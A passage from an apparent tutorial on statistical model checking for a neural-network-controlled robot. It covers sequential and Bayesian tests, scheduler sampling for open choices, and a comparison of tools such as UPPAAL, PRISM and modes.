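The SPRT was no more accurate than a coin toss, but it gave a definite verdict after 68 runs, with no indication that the verdict was unreliable. The normal interval usually reached no verdict. The Azuma test used about 240 million runs without finishing within the experimenters' 60-second limit. The Darling-Robbins test was slow but always correct, and it took only slightly longer than it had with the correct guess.

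A parameter that is too small also wastes runs, though far fewer in sequential tests. With the parameter at 0.001 and p at 0.6, the normal interval used 2.63 million runs and the single sampling plan 676,000, because both fix their sample size in advance. The SPRT used 3,670 and Darling-Robbins 1,990. This is a reason to choose a small d for an SPRT, since it makes the verdict more likely to be right if p is close to the threshold and adds a moderate number of runs if p is far from it.

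Reijsbergen and colleagues do not recommend any one test, since the choice depends on which weakness the user can best tolerate. For a safety requirement, a wrong "yes" is usually worse than a missing verdict or another day of simulation. An SPRT is still suitable if the designers set the lower edge of the indifference region at a probability they would accept for the robot.

### A test that may answer "undecided"

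Younes proposed a variant of the SPRT in 2006 that limits wrong verdicts even inside the indifference region. It runs two SPRTs on the same results. For the robot, the upper test compares p ≥ 0.995 with p ≤ 0.99, and the lower test compares p ≥ 0.99 with p ≤ 0.985. The answer depends on both:

- If both tests favour the higher value, the answer is yes.
- If both favour the lower value, the answer is no.
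- If they disagree, the answer is "undecided".

If p is 0.989, a wrong "yes" requires the upper test to accept p ≥ 0.995 when its other hypothesis, p ≤ 0.99, is true, which has probability at most β. If p is 0.991, a wrong "no" requires the lower test to make the opposite mistake, which has probability at most α. The error limits therefore hold on both sides of 0.99, with no gap between them. However, the variant may not reach a verdict when p is between 0.985 and 0.995, which moves it from the correctness class to the class where the chance of a verdict suffers.

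It needs more runs than the ordinary SPRT because each of its tests has to separate values only 0.005 apart. With 1% error limits throughout and no failures, it returns yes after 913 runs, compared with 455 for the ordinary SPRT. At p = 0.995, the upper test alone takes about 2,900 runs on average, compared with 990. At p = 0.985, the lower test takes about 4,200, compared with 750. Both the 2,900 and the 4,200 are still below the 10,578 runs of the interval test.

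Reijsbergen and colleagues warn that a program must record each test's verdict when its score first reaches a limit. One test will normally finish before the other, and the runs continue until both have finished. By then, the score of the test that finished first may have drifted back across its limit, so the error limits no longer apply if the program checks only the final scores.

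## Using Bayesian estimates and tests

Bayesian statistics can give the probability that this particular robot meets its requirement. The methods so far only limit how often a procedure gives a wrong answer, and a confidence level is not the probability that the requirement is met. To use Bayesian statistics, the user must first supply a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p was before any runs. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the results to give the posterior, the distribution of p after the runs. The posterior density at any value u is proportional to the prior density at u times the probability of the observed results if p were u.

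### Updating by adding counts

The calculation is easy if the prior is a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to

u^(a−1) · (1 − u)^(b−1)

If p = u, a given sequence with x successes and m failures has probability uˣ(1 − u)ᵐ. Multiplying this by the Beta(a, b) prior density and normalizing gives Beta(a + x, b + m), so updating the prior only requires adding the successes to a and the failures to b. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, which treats all values of p as equally plausible.

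For the retrained robot, with 996 successes and 4 failures, a uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(997, 5). Its mean is 997/1,002, or about 0.995, and the posterior probability that p ≥ 0.99 is about 0.97.

### Estimating p

Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke use this posterior to decide when to stop sampling. The user chooses a prior, a half-width ε and a required posterior probability, such as 0.99. After every run, the algorithm does the following:

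1. It computes the posterior mean, (x + a)/(n + a + b).
2. It places an interval of width 2ε around the mean, and shifts the interval inwards if one end would fall below 0 or above 1.
3. It stops if the posterior probability of the interval exceeds the required value.

With a uniform prior, ε = 0.01 and a required probability of 0.99, the estimate takes 227 runs if the robot never fails in any of them. The interval then extends from 0.98 to 1, and its posterior probability is 1 − 0.98²²⁸, or just over 0.99.

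### The Bayes factor test

For a yes-or-no answer, Jha, Clarke and colleagues (2009), in *A Bayesian Approach to Model Checking Biological Systems*, introduced a test based on the Bayes factor:

B = P(results if p ≥ θ) / P(results if p < θ)

Each of these probabilities is an average over many values of p, weighted by the prior. The likelihood ratio in the SPRT compares only two values of p. The Bayes factor measures how much the results change the odds:

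posterior odds of p ≥ θ = B × prior odds of p ≥ θ

Let π be the prior probability that p ≥ θ, and F the posterior probability that p < θ. Then

B = ((1 − π)/π) · (1/F − 1)

The user chooses a limit T. The test accepts when B rises above T, rejects when it falls below 1/T, and otherwise continues. The statistician Harold Jeffreys regarded a Bayes factor above 100 as decisive evidence.

### A fuel controller with failing sensors

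Zuliani and colleagues applied both methods to a simulated fuel controller for a petrol engine. Three of its sensors fail randomly and independently, and each fault lasts one second. The controller can compensate for one failed sensor, but it shuts the engine down if two or more fail together. The property they checked is that the fuel flow never stays at zero for a full second within 100 seconds.

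The next table shows the results with uniform priors. The tests used T = 1,000, and the estimates used a half-width of 0.01 and a posterior probability of 0.99.

| Mean seconds between faults, by sensor | Is p ≥ 0.9? | Is p ≥ 0.99? | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | no, 8 runs | no, 2 runs | 0.356, 15,205 runs |
| 10, 8, 9 | no, 710 runs | no, 8 runs | 0.853, 8,331 runs |
| 20, 10, 20 | yes, 44 runs | no, 1,626 runs | 0.984, 1,121 runs |
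| 30, 30, 30 | yes, 44 runs | yes, 239 runs | 0.996, 227 runs |

The longest test took 67 minutes on a desktop computer, and computing the Bayes factors took about one second of that. Tests took longest when p was near the threshold, and estimates took longest when p was near the middle of its range.

The paper compares the 227 runs in the last row with the 211,933 required by a Chernoff-Hoeffding bound. The journal version, Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Stateflow/Simulink*, lowers the Chernoff-Hoeffding figure to 23,026, and the two-sided Okamoto bound gives 26,492. Most of the remaining saving comes from stopping early. For example, with a 99% Clopper-Pearson interval recomputed after every run, sampling would have stopped after 263 runs without a failure.

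Kim (2013), in *Hybrid Statistical Model Checking Technique for Reliable Safety Critical Systems*, repeated the study with the same property and the fault rates in the first row, but estimated p at about 0.886 instead of 0.356. Both studies had intervals extending only 0.01 either side of the estimate, so sampling error can't plausibly explain the gap, and the two simulated systems must have differed.

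### Accepting the robot after 69 runs

Suppose the designers test p ≥ 0.99 with a uniform prior and T = 100, and the robot never fails. After n runs, the posterior probability that p < 0.99 is 0.99ⁿ⁺¹. The Bayes factor is therefore

B = 99 · (1/0.99ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

The Bayes factor reaches 101 after 69 runs, and the test accepts. But the posterior probability that the robot meets the requirement is then only 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.505. Raising that probability to 0.99 takes 458 runs. The SPRT with 1% error limits takes 455, and a fixed test with 99% confidence takes 459.

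The difference between 69 and 458 comes from the prior odds. A uniform prior gives p ≥ 0.99 a probability of 0.01, so the odds start at 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 101 only brings them to about even.

The designers could instead give each hypothesis a prior probability of one half, spread evenly over its own range of p. The Bayes factor after 69 runs would still be 101, because it depends only on how the prior spreads probability within each hypothesis, but the posterior probability would be 0.99. This prior assumes that the robot is as likely as not to succeed at least 99% of the time.

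The effect is larger at stricter thresholds. Jha and colleagues accepted p ≥ 0.9999 for a model of a yeast protein after 99 runs. With their uniform prior, the posterior probability of that claim is about 0.01. Their run counts match the formula for B given above with T = 100, although the formula printed in their paper leaves out the factor (1 − π)/π. Without that factor, the robot's test would take 459 runs instead of 69.

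### What the error bound averages over

Zuliani and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong verdict is at most 1/T for any prior. The proof uses the argument behind the SPRT's strict limits, with the Bayes factor in place of the likelihood ratio.

However, the bound on wrong acceptance limits only the average error over all values of p below θ, weighted by the prior. It applies to robots drawn at random from the prior, but the error for a robot with one particular p can be much larger. The next table gives the probability that a robot with p below θ passes with no failures. The full probability of wrong acceptance is higher, because the test can also accept after some failures.

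| True p | T = 100 (69 successes) | T = 1,000 (239 successes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9% | under 0.001% |
| 0.98 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 0.985 | 35% | 2.7% |
| 0.989 | 47% | 7.1% |
| Average over all p below 0.99 | 0.7% | 0.04% |
| Published bound | 1% | 0.1% |

The average is low because a uniform prior includes many very unreliable robots. About half of the robots below the threshold would fail more than half the time, and they have almost no chance of 69 successes in a row. They bring down the average without making the test better at detecting a robot with p = 0.98.

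A larger T reduces these errors but can't remove them close to the threshold. If p is exactly 0.99, the test still ends with probability 1, so at least one of its two verdicts has probability one half or more. A robot whose p is very slightly to the side of 0.99 where that verdict is wrong gets it almost as often. Jha and colleagues count it as an advantage that their test needs no indifference region, but this is possible only because the test limits the average error.

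The test can wrongly accept a particular system with a probability well above the bound. Wang, Komuravelli and colleagues (2011) describe T = 1,000 as giving a probability of error below 0.001 in *Analog Circuit Verification by Statistical Model Checking*. They simulated an amplifier whose transistors vary through manufacturing and, after 693 simulations without a failure, accepted that its output range was adequate with probability at least 0.999. An amplifier with p = 0.998, which fails twice as often as allowed, would pass 693 simulations in a row about 25% of the time. Limiting the probability of wrong acceptance to 0.001 for every p below 0.999 would take 6,905 simulations without a failure.

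Kim's experiments on the fuel controller show the same problem. With T = 1,000, the test accepted p ≥ 0.9 in one of five trials, although the estimate was 0.886 and its narrow interval lay entirely below 0.9. Five trials are too few to measure an error rate, but if the rate for this system were at most 0.001, the probability of one or more wrong verdicts in five trials would be at most about 0.5%.

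Zuliani and colleagues extend the bound to their estimation algorithm by treating the final interval as a hypothesis. But the proof for the Bayes factor requires a hypothesis chosen before sampling, so it doesn't apply to an interval that depends on the results. However, averaged over the prior, the interval does contain p with at least the required probability.

### A second prior

Suppose the designers are more optimistic and use a Beta(99, 1) prior, which is equivalent to adding 98 imaginary successes to a uniform prior. The prior probability that p ≥ 0.99 is then 0.63.

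| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(99, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of p ≥ 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Posterior probability after 69 successes | 0.505 | 0.815 |
| Bayes factor after 69 successes | 101 | 2.6 |
| Successes needed for a posterior probability of 0.99 | 458 | 360 |
| Successes needed for a Bayes factor above 100 | 69 | 413 |

With the optimistic prior, Beta(99, 1), the posterior probability reaches 0.99 after 98 fewer runs, but the Bayes factor test needs six times as many. Under this prior, a robot that misses the requirement probably misses it narrowly and could easily succeed 69 times in a row, so those successes are much weaker evidence that the robot meets the requirement.

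The 2013 paper argues that the choice of prior matters little, because runs are usually easy to generate and enough evidence will outweigh a reasonably wrong prior. This is true of the posterior but not of the Bayes factor. After the retrained robot's 996 successes and 4 failures, the posterior probability that p ≥ 0.99 is 0.97 with the uniform prior and 0.985 with the optimistic one, while the Bayes factors are about 3,400 and 39. The paper also warns that if a prior gives some range of p zero probability, no amount of evidence can change that.

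Jha and colleagues also compared three priors: one meant to be neutral, one that favoured the correct answer and one that was misleading. The test was fastest with the prior that favoured the correct answer. With the misleading prior, it was worse at distinguishing values of p on either side of the threshold, although it still worked well when p was far from the threshold.

### Using earlier evidence

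A prior lets designers include what they already know. If they have tested the same network in the same simulator before, they can add the old counts to the new ones. If they have retrained the network since, the old runs came from a different system. They can still give those runs less weight, for example by counting 1,000 old runs as 50, but the choice of 50 is a judgement that the new results may not justify.

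In the fuel-control study, priors concentrated around the true value reduced the longest test from 1,626 runs to 1,463 and another from 710 to 255. According to *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Stateflow/Simulink*, these priors came from running the estimation algorithm first. The reported savings do not account for those earlier runs.

The other attraction is that a posterior probability directly answers the question designers tend to ask. It also describes how often a conclusion would be correct over repeated use. *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (2024) calls posterior probabilities calibrated if, among cases where a model receives probability q, that model is correct in a fraction q. Posterior probabilities are calibrated in this sense for robots drawn at random from the prior. If real development teams produce a different mix of robots, conclusions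 with a posterior probability of 0.99 may be correct more or less than 99% of the time.

A frequentist would object that a safety requirement concerns one robot with one fixed p, so the error limit should hold for that p regardless of prior beliefs. The estimation algorithm does not meet this standard. With a uniform prior, ε = 0.01 and a required probability of 0.99, its interval lies entirely above a true p of 0.979 in at least 1.6% of repetitions, which exceeds the 1% error limit.

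Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke reply that weak priors usually give good coverage even in small samples, and that Bayesian and ordinary intervals converge as the number of runs grows. An error rate of 1.6% instead of 1% may be acceptable for an estimate. The Bayes factor test with T = 100 is harder to defend, since it passes a robot with p = 0.98 at least a quarter of the time. Designers who want to use Bayesian methods for a safety decision can set the limit on the posterior probability instead of the Bayes factor, and check by simulation how often the complete procedure accepts robots with p just below the threshold.

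## Checking systems with unresolved choices

The methods described so far, Bayesian or not, assume that p is a single number, but if a person may walk through the robot's room, p depends on what that person does.

### A range of probabilities

Suppose a person stands beside the robot's path. When the robot comes near, the person either stays put or steps forward. The robot succeeds with probability 0.999 if the person stays put and 0.983 if the person steps forward. Each scheduler, or rule for settling this choice, gives its own p. "Always stay put" gives 0.999, "always step forward" gives 0.983, and random mixtures of the two give values in between. The model therefore has a minimum and a maximum satisfaction probability:

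p_min = the lowest p that any scheduler gives

p_max = the highest p that any scheduler gives

Whether p_min or p_max matters depends on who makes the choice. If the requirement has to hold whatever the person does, p_min must be at least 0.99. If the designers make the choice themselves, for example by picking a speed setting, they want to know p_max and which scheduler achieves it.

*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) points out that many tools pick an option uniformly at random when a simulation reaches an open choice. With two equally likely options, the robot's p is (0.999 + 0.983)/2 = 0.991. Given enough runs, the robot would pass, even though it misses the requirement when the person always steps forward.

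Choosing by coin toss is more misleading when the worst case requires several specific choices in a row. Suppose the person steps left or right ten times, and the robot gets stuck only if the person copies its swerve every time. A person who chooses by coin toss does this in about one run in 1,024, so p is about 0.999, but if the person always copies the robot, p is 0.

*Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a computer virus spreading through a network. A model that assigns a probability to each possible next target doesn't account for a virus that picks its targets deliberately, so its estimate of the danger to a particular machine can be badly wrong.

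Some unresolved choices do not affect the property being checked. For example, the order of two unrelated events that occur at the same instant may not matter. In that case p_min and p_max are equal, and choosing the order at random does not change the result.

### Naming a scheduler with one integer

To find p_min by sampling, a program has to simulate many different schedulers. Storing a scheduler as a table takes one entry for every state with a choice, which gives up the memory advantage of sampling. Lightweight scheduler sampling replaces the table with a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. It works like this:

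1. The program draws a random integer σ, which names the scheduler, and keeps it for a whole batch of runs.
2. It simulates until the run reaches a state with k > 1 options.
3. It joins the digits of σ and of the current state into one long number, hashes that number and divides the result by k. The remainder picks the option.
4. It draws all the random steps, such as sensor noise, from a separate generator with a new seed for each run.
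5. After the batch, it estimates p for this scheduler from the successes, as for any system without open choices.

For example, suppose the states are numbered from 0 to 15, and the hash of σ and s is the remainder when 16σ + s is divided by 101. The person stays put if the hash is even and steps forward if it is odd, so the single integer σ determines the whole table of choices.

| Scheduler σ | State 3 | State 4 | State 12 |
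|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83, step | 84, stay | 92, stay |
| 6 | 99, step | 100, stay | 7, step |
| 7 | 14, stay | 15, step | 23, step |

Scheduler 5 always chooses to step forward in state 3, regardless of how the run reached that state. The program computes the choice for each state when needed and then discards it, so it uses the same amount of memory for a billion states as for sixteen. Real tools use hash functions that scramble their input far more thoroughly than the one in this example.

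If an ordinary random-number generator with a fixed seed made the choices, the person could never react to the robot, because the third choice, for example, would be the same in every run, whatever state the run had reached.

The program can also hash the whole history of a run, which allows schedulers with memory. It can update the hash at each step from the previous hash and the new state, so it does not have to store the history. For the robot's 20-second limit, including the clock in the state is enough. A person can then act differently with two seconds left than with fifteen.

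The scheduler can react only to what goes into the hash. If the input includes the floor's grip, the program will sample people who somehow know the grip, so leaving it out restricts the search to people who can't see it.

Another problem is that the robot's position is continuous, so two runs almost never pass through exactly the same position. The hashes of two nearly identical positions are unrelated, so every choice would effectively be a new random draw, and every sampled scheduler would have about the same p. The designers can avoid this by rounding the inputs before hashing them, for example to half a metre and one second, so that the same inputs recur in many runs.

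### Reporting the lowest of many estimates

The simplest search draws m schedulers, estimates p for each and reports the lowest estimate. That estimate is probably too low, because taking the minimum favors schedulers that had unlucky runs as well as those with low p. Suppose 100 schedulers all have p = 0.99 and each gets 1,000 runs. Each has 10 failures on average, but there is about an even chance that at least one has 19 or more, which gives an estimate of 0.981 or lower.

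Ordinary intervals don't account for this selection. If each of 100 independent intervals misses its true value 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of them misses is 99.4%. The correction is to make every interval stricter, so that all m are right at once with probability 1 − δ. Each one may then have an error probability of 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m), which is close to δ/m. With the Okamoto bound, the number of runs per scheduler becomes

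n ≥ ln(2 / (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m))) / (2ε²)

For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the required number of runs is 18,445 for one scheduler, 41,344 for each of 100 and 64,369 for each of 10,000. With 10,000 schedulers, the correction multiplies the runs per scheduler by only about 3.5, but the total is 644 million runs.

Yes-or-no tests need the same correction. According to the 2014 paper by D'Argenio and colleagues, a method that Henriques and colleagues published in 2012 kept testing new schedulers until one passed, without adjusting the error limits. Such a search returns a wrong answer if it runs long enough.

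### Discarding poor candidates in rounds

Most of those 644 million runs would go to schedulers that are obviously not the worst. Smart sampling, which D'Argenio and colleagues introduced in 2014, moves the runs to the promising candidates. The user sets a budget for each round, say 100,000 runs. To find the person who makes the robot fail most often, the program does the following:

1. **Rough search.** It gives 317 random schedulers 317 runs each, since 317 is about the square root of 100,000. Suppose the worst of them fails in 5% of its runs.
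2. **Wide search.** At that rate, one failure takes about 20 runs on average. The program therefore gives 20 runs each to 5,000 new schedulers and keeps those with at least one failure. A scheduler with a failure probability of 0.05 survives this step 64% of the time, and one with 0.001 survives 2% of the time.
3. **Elimination.** It divides 100,000 fresh runs equally among the survivors, drops the half with the fewest failures and repeats. The remaining schedulers get about twice as many runs in each round.

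The program stops once every scheduler still in the search has had enough runs for the required ε and δ. The correction only has to cover the schedulers in that last round, because the final estimates do not include the earlier results used to select them.

Smart sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. To estimate the probability of a second collision in a wireless-network protocol, testing 4,000 schedulers equally took about 270 million runs for each point on a graph, while smart sampling took 1.2 million. Another test modelled a group of tourists who had to agree on a meeting place. The model had about 5 × 10¹⁶ states, too many for an exhaustive checker. The experimenters inferred from smaller versions of the model that the true minimum probabilities of meeting within 20 and 25 steps were 0.5 and 0.75. Smart sampling gave estimates of 0.496 and 0.745 within a few tens of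 seconds on 64 processor cores.

*Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) extends the approach from probabilities to average costs.

### A bound on one side only

Every sampled scheduler is a possible behaviour, so p_min can't be higher than its p. If one sampled person brings the robot's success probability down to 0.97, and the corrected interval's upper end is 0.98, the designers know with the stated confidence that the robot misses its 0.99 requirement. If the lowest interval among 10,000 sampled people lies entirely above 0.99, they know only that none of those 10,000 breaks the requirement, and someone they didn't sample still might.

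Conversely, a scheduler that achieves probability p shows that p_max is at least p. The designers can use that scheduler, but a better one may exist.

The chance that a search finds a near-worst scheduler depends on how common such schedulers are. If they make up 1% of all schedulers, 459 random draws include at least one with 99% probability, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. But this share is normally unknown. Calculating it requires knowing how low p can go and which schedulers come close to that minimum, and D'Argenio and colleagues (2025) remark that finding the share would essentially solve the original problem.

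The share can also be tiny. If the worst case requires one particular option in each of k states with two options, the share is 1/2ᵏ.

| Share of near-worst schedulers | Draws to find one with 99% probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 1/2¹⁰ (10 required choices) | 4,714 |
| 1/2²⁰ (20 required choices) | 4.8 million |
| 1/2³⁰ (30 required choices) | 4.9 billion |

The last number is larger than the 4.3 billion schedulers that can be numbered with a 32-bit integer. Choices that don't affect the property leave the share of near-optimal schedulers unchanged, so a model can have a huge number of schedulers and still be easy to search. The 2014 experiments suggest that near-optimal schedulers are not rare in standard benchmarks, but smart sampling missed the true values by more than its stated error on one protocol, in which a ring of processes recovers from errors.

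A complete list of behaviours avoids the problem. If the designers decide that only ten scripted people matter, they can test all ten with an error probability of δ/10 each. The lowest of the ten lower limits is then a lower bound on the minimum over the people on the list, and the lowest of the ten upper limits is an upper bound on it.

### Several objectives at once

Designers often want to trade one objective against another, such as the robot's success probability against its energy use. A scheduler is Pareto-optimal if no other scheduler improves one objective without making another worse, and the results of all such schedulers form the Pareto front. Exhaustive checkers have computed these fronts for over a decade. D'Argenio and colleagues published the first sampling-based method for computing them in November 2025.

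Their program estimates every objective for each sampled scheduler, which gives one interval per objective, and these intervals form a box. It then takes the most pessimistic corner of each box and joins the outermost corners. Points on the lines between corners are also achievable, because a user can choose at random between two schedulers before each run. With the stated confidence, every point in the enclosed region is achievable. The true front may lie well beyond this region because sampling can miss the best schedulers, which is also why sampling bounds p_min from one side only.

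The experiments covered 40 versions of 15 models. Each experiment used about a million runs to select schedulers and another million fresh runs to evaluate the ones it kept. The next table compares some of the results with exhaustive checking. The last column gives the factor by which the sampled results would have to improve to cover the whole true front, so a factor of 1 means they already cover it. The ranges span all the algorithms and settings tried.

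| Model | States | Exhaustive checker | Sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree, two objectives | 2,560 | 1.0 s | 1.5–13 s | 1.01–1.08 |
| Deep-sea treasure, medium | 532,000 | 3.8 min | 2.4–22 s | 1.35–1.71 |
| Deep-sea treasure, large | 26.1 million | over 1 hour | 2.5–28 s | 1.71–3.08 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 10.7 million | 15 min | 5.6–13 s | 7.3–18.7 |
| Breakable bottles | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 9.8–28 s | 43.5–117 |
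| Resource gathering | 3,460 | 0.1 s | over 10 min | – |

Sampling took seconds on models that the exhaustive checker could not finish in an hour. However, some of its answers were very poor, and a user without the true front could not tell which. On many of the racetrack models the factor was infinite. This happens when the lowest possible cost is zero and no sampled scheduler achieves it, because no finite factor reduces a positive cost to zero. Results also varied noticeably with the random seed used to pick the schedulers.

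Trying many schedulers briefly usually worked better than trying fewer at length. Starting with 3,333 schedulers and 30 runs each generally gave better results than starting with 100 schedulers and 1,000 runs each. The most successful algorithm replaced discarded schedulers with new ones and gave the best result on 28 of the 37 model versions that had a clear winner.

### Learning the transition probabilities

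*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) bounds the optimum from both sides. The program samples individual transitions instead of whole schedulers. For every state and option it reaches, it counts how often each next state follows and turns the counts into intervals for the transition probabilities.

Suppose the program has sampled each of the person's two options 10,000 times. The robot got past in 99% of cases when the person stayed put and in 95% when the person stepped forward. With δ = 0.05 split equally between the options, the Okamoto half-width is about 0.015, which gives intervals of 0.975 to 1 for staying put and 0.935 to 0.965 for stepping forward. Since these are the only options, the minimum probability of getting past lies between 0.935 and 0.965 if both intervals hold.

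For longer runs, the program solves the same kind of equations as an exhaustive checker, with a minimum over the options a in each state:

v(s) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · v(s′)

The program solves them once with the least favourable transition probabilities within the intervals and once with the most favourable. If every interval contains the true probability, the true value lies between the two solutions. With 30 states and two options in each, the program has to estimate the transition probabilities for 60 pairs of a state and an option, whereas there are about a billion schedulers to sample.

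Loops need special treatment when the program looks for a maximum. If the robot can either wait in a corner or leave with a 0.9 chance of success, the corner's value v satisfies v = max(v, 0.9). The correct value is 0.9, but v = 1 also satisfies the equation, so an upper bound that starts at 1 would stay there. Ashok and colleagues detect sets of states in which a run can stay forever, and lower their upper bound to the value of the best exit.

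An earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee would have had to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before its first update, even on some systems with 12 states. The 2019 algorithm often gave reasonably precise results within minutes. It also handles games, in which one side tries to raise the probability and the other to lower it. That would suit designers who want to optimise a robot's open choices against the worst possible behaviour from a person.

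The method has to store counts for the states it visits, so its memory use grows with the model. It also has to recognise each state exactly, and it needs either a lower limit on the transition probabilities or the number of possible next states for each option. Without one of these, it could never rule out a rare transition it had not yet seen. Applying the method to the robot would first require dividing its continuous room into a finite number of cells and allowing for the resulting error.

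### Reusing the error budget

Most learning-based procedures work in rounds. In each round they sample transitions, compute intervals, and solve the model, and they repeat this with more data until the two bounds are close enough. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner et al., June 2026) reports that six earlier papers allow the full error probability δ in every round. This invalidates their correctness proofs, because it amounts to repeatedly checking an ordinary interval and stopping when it looks good.

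The published results may still be right. Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case where the existing programs reliably fail, because the programs use the Okamoto bound, which gives much wider intervals than necessary. A user who switched to the tighter Clopper-Pearson interval would lose this unintended extra margin for error.

Ashok and colleagues had avoided the mistake in their published method by halving the permitted error δ in each round, although a bug in their original code meant that it was not divided properly. If δ starts at 0.05, it is about 0.00005 by the tenth round, which makes each Okamoto interval 1.7 times as wide as it would be with the full δ.

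The new method first divides δ among the pairs of states and options, then gives each pair a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the program checks it. The program can therefore update its bounds after every transition and direct the next runs to where they are most useful. The method's most efficient version bounds the average value of the next state directly instead of bounding each transition probability.

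Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 16 benchmark models and scored each by how many samples it needed relative to the best method for each model. A corrected version of the 2019 algorithm scored 50, hence their claim that the new approach needs 50 times fewer samples on average. The best single new method scored 1.3, so always using it would take about 38 times fewer samples than the corrected algorithm. Part of the improvement does not depend on confidence sequences. The old scheme of separate rounds scored 5.9 when it used Clopper-Pearson intervals and reduced the permitted error more slowly from round to round.

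## Choosing a tool and checking its defaults

A statistical model checker combines a simulator, a monitor and a statistical method in one program. The tools differ most in what the user has to supply. Some accept only models written in their own language, so the robot's designers would have to describe the room, the physics and the network a second time. Others attach to an existing simulator. The tools' default statistical methods also differ, and many are unsound.

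### What each tool needs

JANI is a file format that several model checkers share, and a Petri net is a model in which events move tokens between places. A dash in the table marks a point to check in the tool's manual.

| Tool | Model | Properties | Open choices | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPPAAL SMC | Communicating timed automata with random delays and differential equations | Time-bounded temporal logic | Random pick | C or C++ library |
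| PRISM | PRISM language | Probabilities and average costs | Random pick, with a warning | Decisions written into the model |
| modes (Modest Toolset) | Modest, JANI, xSADF | Reaching a goal while avoiding something; average costs | Scheduler sampling, or an error | Research extension in which the network acts as the scheduler |
| Plasma Lab | PRISM and biological languages; plug-ins for Matlab and SystemC | Bounded linear temporal logic | Up to the simulator | Inside a plug-in simulator |
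| COSMOS | Stochastic Petri nets | HASL, in which an automaton reads the run | Model must give probabilities | – |
| MultiVeStA | Any simulator in Java, C or Python | MultiQuaTEx | Up to the simulator | Inside the simulator |
| SMC Storm | JANI | Bounded temporal properties | – | – |
| SCAN | Program graphs with clocks and probabilities | – | A policy picks each action | – |

MultiVeStA takes the least extra work for a team that already has a simulator. It requires only that the simulator can produce independent random runs, according to *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026). The user writes a short adapter that restarts the simulator, advances it by one step and returns named values, such as the robot's clearance. In a MultiQuaTEx query, `#` advances the simulation and `s.rval("clearance")` reads the value. Researchers have used the tool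 on public transport, security threats and robots. Blando and colleagues applied it to a simulated economy and estimated average output at 21 points in time with a single query. Each estimate has its own confidence interval, so at the 95% level about one of the 21 intervals would miss the true value on average.

UPPAAL SMC needs its own model of the robot but can call the network directly. The user compiles the network into a shared library and declares its functions in the model. According to UPPAAL's *External Functions* page, this works from version 5.0 onwards, with official support only on Linux. The functions can exchange numbers and one-dimensional arrays, which is enough for a list of distance readings and two wheel speeds. The page also warns about libraries that keep internal state. If a network with memory carried information from one run into the next, the runs would no longer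 be independent, so the user has to store that memory in the model's variables or reset it at the start of each run.

The tools also treat continuous motion differently. UPPAAL solves the equations of motion numerically, which adds a small error that the confidence level does not cover. *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events* (Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2020) explains that the tool modes avoids this error, but only if every quantity changes at a constant rate between events. A robot that turns while driving breaks this condition, so the designers would have to update its position in small steps.

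PRISM's variables are whole numbers or true-or-false values, so the designers would have to put the robot's position on a grid and write the network's decision for every cell into the model. PRISM also stops each run after 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if the property is still undecided. With one step per millisecond, the robot's 20 seconds take 20,000 steps, so the designers would have to raise the limit with `-simpathlen`.

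Plasma Lab can use a new simulator through a plug-in, but writing the plug-in requires knowing the library's internal architecture. Budde and colleagues had to use a 2019 Web Archive copy of the tool's documentation, so new users may find little current help.

SMC Storm and SCAN are newer and aimed at robots. Developers are building SMC Storm in an industrial setting, and SCAN is still in development. *The SCAN Statistical Model Checker* (Ghiorzi and Tacchella, 2026) sets out SCAN's formal foundations. SCAN's models cover a robot, its control software and its surroundings, with time advancing in discrete steps. Ghiorzi and Tacchella justify the steps by noting that most signals in control software arrive at fixed sampling rates. The robot's network does run at a fixed rate, ten times a second, but a simulation with steps of a tenth of a second could miss a brief collision.

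### What happens to an open choice

If a UPPAAL model specifies only that a person steps into the robot's path at some moment in the first 20 seconds, UPPAAL draws that moment uniformly from the interval. If the model sets no latest moment, UPPAAL draws the delay from an exponential distribution with a rate the user supplies. When several processes are waiting, the one with the shortest delay moves first, and UPPAAL picks uniformly among the transitions available to it. The result is p under this one random scheduler, and it may be well above p_min.

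PRISM also picks among open choices uniformly at random, but displays a warning. For models that combine open choices with random steps, modes samples many schedulers instead. For the most general models it supports, which have continuous quantities and arbitrary delays, modes stops with an error if the model leaves the timing open.

The output of modes can show which guarantee a result has. In an example from an older version of the Modest Toolset, modes estimated the minimum of an average cost by sampling 1,000 schedulers in about 1.1 million runs. It reported an interval from 9.04 to 9.41, with two notes. One marks the result as an upper bound on the true minimum, because an unsampled scheduler could have a lower average cost. The other, "CLT assumption", means that the interval relies on the normal approximation from the central limit theorem.

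### A query for the robot

Suppose the UPPAAL model has a process called Robot, which moves to a location called Arrived when it reaches the goal and to Crashed, which has no exit, when it touches anything. The query for p is then:

```
Pr[<=20; 9701](<> Robot.Arrived)
```

UPPAAL's *Syntax of Statistical Queries* gives the meaning of each part:

- `<=20` limits each run to 20 units of model time, here seconds. `energy<=20` would limit a clock variable named energy instead, and `#<=20` the number of transitions.
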